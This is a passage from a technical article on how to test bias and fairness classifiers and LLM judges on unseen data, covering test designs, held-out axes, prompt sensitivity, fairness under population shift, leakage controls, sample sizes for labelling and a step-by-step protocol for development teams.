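Checklists and long prompts are slow. Girón and colleagues needed 2.7 seconds per text to answer all ten questions with Gemma 3 27B on one graphics card. At that speed, a million texts would take about a month. RoBERTa-base would take under four hours at the 13 milliseconds per text that Majumdar and colleagues measured on their own hardware.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a common solution. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers with high recall first select the relevant content, and a slower model then checks it against a detailed policy. This saves most of the computation, but in bias detection, an axis missing from the fast classifier's training would still limit the system, because the slower model only checks what the classifier selects. Suppose the fast classifier was never trained on age and catches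 35% of age bias. Even if the slower model recognises 95% of the age bias it receives, the system finds only 0.35 × 0.95, or 33%. A developer could reduce the loss by also sending a random sample of the rejected texts to the slower model.

### Can a model find the axes itself?

Even a detector that can apply any definition it is given needs someone to think of axes such as caste or age. Eloundou and colleagues partly automated this kind of discovery. Their algorithm shows a language model samples of a chatbot's answers to two groups of users and asks it to suggest short descriptions of how the answers differ, such as "uses more technical terminology". It then returns the descriptions that fit the two groups' answers at statistically different rates.

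The researchers call each result an "axis of difference", but these are ways in which answers vary, not bias axes such as age or religion. They chose the groups beforehand, using two genders and four races. The algorithm could reveal an unexpected way ChatGPT treats women differently, but it could not discover caste bias unless someone first supplied names associated with different castes. *BiasScope* (2026), which aims to detect the biases of LLM judges automatically, likewise starts from a library of known biases, including gender and racial stereotypes.

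A detector could instead name the target group in its own words, as the annotators of the Social Bias Inference Corpus did. They named about 1,000 groups, which the developers of BiasAlert then reduced to seven types. If a model did the same for a sample of new texts, a developer could see which groups come up often but are not covered by the current list. The model would still miss groups whose stereotypes it does not recognise, so people who know those groups would need to read some of the texts it labels unbiased.

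## How should a fairness tool be tested on data it has not seen?

Researchers tested most of the detectors described so far on whichever public datasets were available. A score on such a dataset reflects only the changes from the training data that the dataset contains. The table lists five test designs, ordered from least to most informative about a particular use.

| Test design | What is new in the test | What the test exposes | What the test hides |
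|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Individual texts | Memorised training texts | Any change of style, definition, prevalence or axis |
| Held-out dataset | The source, and usually the definition and prevalence | The combined loss from all three kinds of shift | The separate causes, and axes that both datasets lack |
| Held-out group on a covered axis | One target group, such as Hindus | Reliance on names and stereotypes of familiar groups | Missing axes, new styles and new definitions |
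| Held-out axis | Every group on one axis | Failure to recognise a new kind of bias | New styles, definitions and prevalences |
| Labelled sample from the place of use | Everything that differs there | The total loss for that use | The causes, and losses in other places or later on |

Tools that remove bias from language models or measure it in images have the same problem as bias classifiers, and tests of these tools show how much the choice of design matters.

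### A random split and two other datasets

In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) retrained language models that assigned higher probability to stereotyped answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with the options "women" and "men". Their training lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer, raises that of the other, and penalises any difference between the two probabilities. It also keeps the model's behaviour on neutral questions close to the original.

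The measure of bias is the gap between the probabilities of the two answers, where 0 means no preference and 1 means total preference. The table gives this gap before and after training. The first column of results uses held-out questions from the training dataset, and the other two use the gender questions from BBQ and CrowS-Pairs.

| Model | Socio-economic questions | BBQ | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
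| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.360 → 0.225 | 0.616 → 0.427 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.621 → 0.328 | 0.654 → 0.488 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.519 → 0.469 | 0.631 → 0.600 |

The method removed 85% to 93% of the gap on the socio-economic questions, but only 5% to 47% on BBQ and CrowS-Pairs. All three tests are about gender, so a missing bias axis cannot explain the difference. BBQ and CrowS-Pairs cover topics other than money, and they refer to people by names and pronouns that the training questions lacked.

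Arzaghi and colleagues conclude that the method captures broad patterns of gender bias. That seems justified for Gemma on BBQ, but not for Phi, which improved very little on either outside dataset. After training, Phi had the smallest gap of the three models on the socio-economic questions but the largest on both outside datasets. A developer who chose a model using only the socio-economic questions would therefore have picked the worst one for the outside datasets.

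### Photographs and generated images

A tool's score on a held-out dataset is more informative when compared with the score of a tool trained on similar data, as with King and colleagues' stereotype classifiers. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for classifiers that label the gender, age group and race of a face. Auditors use these classifiers to find out whom an image generator tends to depict.

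Chen and colleagues tested two classifiers on 518 generated images. One was trained only on FairFace, a collection of photographs. The other was trained on about 120,000 images, roughly 20,000 of them from image generators.

| Training images | Gender (% correct) | Age (% correct) | Race (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace photographs | 87.2 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| Photographs and generated images | 97.9 | 95.4 | 92.3 |

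The classifier trained on photographs scores 7 to 12 points lower, with a margin of error of about 3 points on each of its scores. It makes enough labeling mistakes to distort an audit. If it mislabels men and women equally often, a generator that draws only men will appear to draw 13% women, compared with 2% using the other classifier.

However, the generated training images and the test images apparently came from the same eight generators. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence of performance on images from a new generator. Training on seven generators and testing on the eighth, with each generator held out in turn, would give a better estimate.

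### Holding out a group

Some of the unseen targets in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, such as Czechs, Nepalese and Puerto Ricans, belong to axes that the training data cover, while others, such as pregnant people and veterans, belong to axes that the training data omit. A single score for all the unseen targets combines a test on new groups with a test on new axes. Separate scores would show whether a model that works on a new nationality also works on a new axis.

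The benchmark has eight tests of about 1,000 posts each. One of them uses familiar targets and insults and changes only the words writers use to reject the insults. This exposes detectors that flag people for objecting to hate speech, which a test that changed only the targets would miss.

### Holding out many categories at once

In *Open-DeBias*, Rani, Singh and colleagues (2025) held out an unusually large number of categories. Their benchmark, OpenBiasBench, has 473,602 multiple-choice questions that Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote about photo captions. The 31 categories include race and disability, but also weather and meal times. Some captions contain the answer, and for the rest the correct answer is "unknown".

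Rani and colleagues added small trainable modules to DeBERTa-v3-large and trained them on 300 questions from each of five categories (age, gender, geography, size and weather). They tested the model on these categories and 26 others. Accuracy averages about 0.91 on the training categories and 0.87 on the unseen ones, which looks like nearly complete transfer, but the results for the two types of question are less encouraging.

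| Unseen category | All questions | Correct answer is "unknown" | Caption gives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Race | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Disability | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| Culture | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Socio-economic status | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

The method transferred to some unseen categories, but in others the model mostly learned to say "unknown". For socio-economic status, the correct answer is almost always "unknown", so a model that always gave that answer would score about 0.99. If answerable and unanswerable questions counted equally, the score would be 0.90 for race and 0.49 for socio-economic status. For culture, the model answered 57% of the answerable questions correctly before any of this training and 7% afterwards.

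Rani and colleagues also trained the modules on BBQ and tested them on OpenBiasBench. This version scored only 0.72 on disability questions, even though it had trained on that category. The version trained on OpenBiasBench scored 0.98 without having seen any disability questions. On this measure, training on the same source helped more than training on the same category, but the BBQ version did better on the few answerable questions (0.59 against 0.28).

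A test within BBQ gave even better results. After training on five BBQ categories, the model scored at least 0.91 on both types of question in every other single-axis category. Li and colleagues' probes, by contrast, lost at least 10 points when they moved between BBQ categories. The model probably scored well because all of BBQ follows one rule, which is to answer "unknown" unless the story gives the answer. A model can learn that rule from questions about age and apply it to nationality without recognising a stereotype about either.

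A test of a bias classifier on a held-out axis should use texts from several sources, as Yoder and colleagues did. The developer also has to remove training texts that target both the held-out axis and another axis. The developer should then train a second classifier on the same number of texts, with all the axes included. The difference between the two classifiers' scores on the same test estimates how much leaving out the axis lowers performance.

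### The form of the question

The result of a bias test can also depend on how the tester asks the question. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) presented 200 stereotypes to eight language models through 401 templates that varied the task, the role assigned to the model, the perspective, the sentiment and the wording.

In a separate check, they asked each model whether it agreed with each stereotype, using five equivalent wordings. The answer changed at least once for 17.1% of model-stereotype pairs. Some of this is ordinary randomness. In a matched comparison, 6.3% of answers changed when they asked the same question three times, compared with 10.5% when they used three different wordings. The share of stereotypes a model endorsed varied by 5 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model.

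The models' ranking was fairly stable across wordings, but less stable when Gan and colleagues turned the same stereotypes into tasks in the style of four benchmarks, including BBQ, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Of the 28 pairs of models, 9 changed order at least once.

They then compared ways to spend a budget of 200 answers per model. The target was the model's average score over 360 templates.

| How the 200 answers were chosen | Average error (points) | Model pairs in the wrong order |
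|---|---|---|
| All from one template | 10.6 | 20.6% |
| At random from all templates | 1.9 | 4.8% |
| Spread evenly over 18 kinds of template | 1.8 | 5.5% |

An unusual template shifts all 200 answers in the same direction, so using it to ask about more stereotypes does not correct the shift. A test of an LLM judge has the same weakness if it uses a single prompt. A team should try several prompts or report the score as a result for that prompt only.

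### Fairness guarantees when the population changes

Ordinary prediction models, such as those that assess loan applications, often come with a fairness guarantee. Demographic parity means the model approves the same share of each group. Equalised odds means recall and the false positive rate are the same for each group. Both are properties of a model on a particular population, and the definition of each determines which changes in that population would make it no longer hold.

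Suppose a model approves 80% of applicants who would repay and 10% of those who would not, for men and women alike. If half of each group would repay, it approves 45% of each. A recession then lowers the share of women who would repay to 30%. Applications from women who would repay look the same as before, as do applications from women who would not. This is label shift within one group. The error rates stay equal for men and women, but the model now approves 31% of women and 45% of men, so demographic parity no longer holds.

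Covariate shift can break equalised odds. Suppose a model's recall is 0.90 for salaried applicants and 0.50 for the self-employed. If three-quarters of creditworthy men and three-quarters of creditworthy women are salaried, recall is 0.80 for both groups. In a region where only a quarter of creditworthy women are salaried, recall for women drops to 0.60, although the model treats each applicant as before.

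Under concept shift, the applicants stay the same but the correct decisions change. The model approves the same share of each group as before, so demographic parity still holds. Equalised odds may not, because it depends on which decisions are correct. If only the relative sizes of the groups change, both guarantees hold, because each compares rates calculated separately for each group.

Arzaghi and colleagues measured both properties on three prediction tasks after applying their unlearning method. Differences between men and women were smaller than with fine-tuned models in 23 of 27 comparisons, but the effect varied by task. For Llama, the equalised-odds gap fell from 0.300 to 0.280 when predicting income but rose from 0.130 to 0.240 when predicting credit risk, where the dataset covered only 1,000 people. Each model was trained and tested on parts of the same dataset, and the employment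 data all came from Utah in 2018, so the results don't show whether the improvements would hold in another state or year.

### Controls that keep a test honest

Test texts that nearly duplicate training texts are the easiest leak to fix. Majumdar and colleagues converted every text to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then removed any test text whose cosine similarity to a training text exceeded 0.9, which came to 3,657 texts, or roughly a sixth of the test half. If a classifier scored 98% on these near-copies and 80% on the other test texts, keeping the near-copies would raise its overall score from 80% to about 83%.

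Two sentences from the same template may fall below a similarity threshold of 0.9 because they name different groups. All the sentences from a template should therefore go on the same side of the split, as should all the versions of a rewritten sentence.

Datasets with different names can also share texts. For example, MGSD and Majumdar and colleagues' benchmark both include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, so these two datasets are not unseen data for a classifier trained on MGSD or the benchmark. Gan and colleagues adapted their 200 stereotypes partly from StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ. A tester has to trace each dataset back to its original texts before calling it unseen.

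Public benchmarks may also be in a language model's pretraining data. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* cites evidence that researchers overstate how well language models generalise if they treat expressions as new only because the fine-tuning data lacks them. The researchers also excluded from their experiments any model that had helped to write the test posts. Texts that were written after a model's training ended, or were never published, are even safer to test on.

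To compare accuracy, precision or F1 between datasets, the tester should draw test sets with the same share of biased texts.

The tester should also fix the threshold, the prompt and the model version before looking at the test labels. For their prediction tasks, Arzaghi and colleagues chose the training checkpoint with the highest test accuracy so that fairness would not influence the choice. That aim is sensible, but a separate validation set would have served it without inflating the reported accuracy. The inflation can be considerable on small datasets. With 200 test records and a true accuracy of 70%, chance alone can move a score by about 6 points either way, and picking the best of several checkpoints tends to select one whose score chance has raised.

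### How many texts to label

The margin of error for recall depends on the number of biased texts in the test. For a 95% interval with a margin of d, the number needed is:

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / d²

The required number of biased texts, n, is largest when recall, r, is 0.5, so a tester who does not know the recall in advance should use that value. A margin of error of 5 percentage points then requires 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 384 biased texts.

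The test set needs 384 biased texts for each axis. If 1% of texts are biased and those are split equally among nine axes, only one text in 900 is biased on a given axis. A random sample would therefore need about 346,000 texts to include 384 biased texts per axis. At 30 seconds per text, one annotator would need nearly 2,900 hours to label them.

| Requirement for each axis | Biased texts per axis | Random texts to label |
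|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points, recall unknown | 384 | 346,000 |
| Within 5 points, recall near 0.85 | 196 | 176,000 |
| Within 10 points, recall unknown | 96 | 86,000 |

Some bias axes are less common than others in real data. If only 2% of the biased texts concerned disability, a random sample would need 1.9 million texts to include 384 on that axis.

Stratified sampling makes the task manageable. The tester divides the collection into parts, labels a larger share of the parts where bias is likely, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling, much as Pinterest does. Suppose a classifier flags 30,000 of a million texts. Annotators label 1,000 of the flagged texts and find 230 biased ones, then label 4,000 of the unflagged texts and find 12.

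Each labelled text in the flagged part represents 30 texts, and each one in the unflagged part represents 242.5. The estimated number of biased texts is 230 × 30 = 6,900 among the flagged texts and 12 × 242.5 = 2,910 among the unflagged ones. Recall is therefore 6,900 / 9,810, or 70%. Without these weights, recall would appear to be 230 / 242, or 95%.

The recall estimate is still imprecise because it relies on just 12 missed texts. Chance variation in that number alone gives recall a range of about 58% to 82%. To narrow this range, the tester can divide the unflagged texts again and label more of those that mention a social group or that a different detector flags.

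Annotators still need to label a random sample of the remaining texts, because bias on an axis that nobody thought of will end up there. Suppose 870,000 texts remain and annotators find no bias in 1,000 of them. The true share could be as high as 0.3%, which would mean about 2,600 missed texts. To rule out a share above 0.05%, annotators would have to label about 6,000 texts and find no bias in any of them.

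It takes less work to collect 384 biased texts for each axis from other sources, or 3,456 in all. Testers can then measure recall on every axis without searching through ordinary text, but this reintroduces the problem of style, since the collected texts may not resemble those on the platform.

### Can performance be predicted without labels?

Labelling text is expensive, so a developer may want to estimate a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled text. One approach uses the classifier's own confidence. If its probabilities are accurate, a text given a 0.9 or 0.1 probability of bias has a 90% chance of being classified correctly, and the average of these chances over all texts predicts the classifier's accuracy.

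This method fails when the new data contains a type of bias missing from the classifier's list of axes. Suppose the list omits age, 10% of the texts in a new collection are age stereotypes, and the classifier gives each of them a 0.1 probability of bias. Suppose also that it is 90% confident on the other texts and right on 90% of them. The predicted accuracy is 90%, but the true accuracy is 81%, because the classifier is 90% confident that each age stereotype is unbiased and is wrong every time.

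Another approach is to run two classifiers and treat their disagreements as a sign of errors. This misses errors that both make, such as when two classifiers trained on data that doesn't cover age bias agree that age stereotypes are unbiased, as they will tend to do. A general language model is a better check on a fine-tuned classifier because it learned from different data, though both can still miss the same biases.

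A developer can also train a model to tell old texts from new ones. If the model succeeds, the new texts differ from the old ones, but this does not show whether the bias classifier makes more errors on them.

No method can reliably estimate a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled data in every case. Two platforms could have exactly the same posts, but only one might count age stereotypes as bias. Any such method would give the same estimate for both platforms, but if 5% of the posts contain age stereotypes, the true accuracies can differ by 5 points.

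Past results on labelled datasets may allow a rough forecast of how a tool will perform on new data. In Tonneau and colleagues' Twitter study, how closely the targets in the datasets matched those in the tweets accounted for about 58% of the variation in the best detector's performance. But the tweets had to be labelled to find out whom the hateful ones targeted.

Unlabelled text is therefore more useful for deciding when and where to label than for replacing labels. A sudden change in the flag rate, or in how often two detectors disagree, is a good reason to label a new sample.

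### A protocol for a development team

1. Write down where the tool will run, what counts as bias there, and which axes matter, including those absent from the training data. Ask people from the affected groups to add to the list.
2. Trace every dataset to its original texts. Keep datasets with a common origin on the same side of the split, remove near-duplicates, and read a sample of the pairs just below the similarity threshold.
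3. Choose the model, prompt and threshold on development data, then freeze them. Decide what recall and false positive rate would be good enough before seeing any test result.
4. Run a random split as a baseline. Then test on at least two datasets of separate origin, including one that covers the same axes as the training data, so that a loss from style or definitions becomes visible.
5. For a classifier that the team trains itself, hold out each axis in turn and compare the result with a classifier trained on equally many texts from all axes. Nine axes require nine additional training runs, which is affordable for a small model. For an LLM judge, try several prompts instead.
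6. Draw a stratified sample from the place of use, with some texts from every part of the collection. Have at least two people label each text without seeing the tool's verdict, and record how often they disagree.
7. Report recall for each axis with its margin of error and the number of biased texts behind it. With 30 texts, the margin can reach 18 points, so the team should treat recall on that axis as unknown. Give the overall false positive rate and the precision at the local prevalence as well.
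8. Label a small new sample at regular intervals, and whenever the platform, its users or its rules change. Include texts that the tool did not flag, and add any new target group found among them to the list from step 1.
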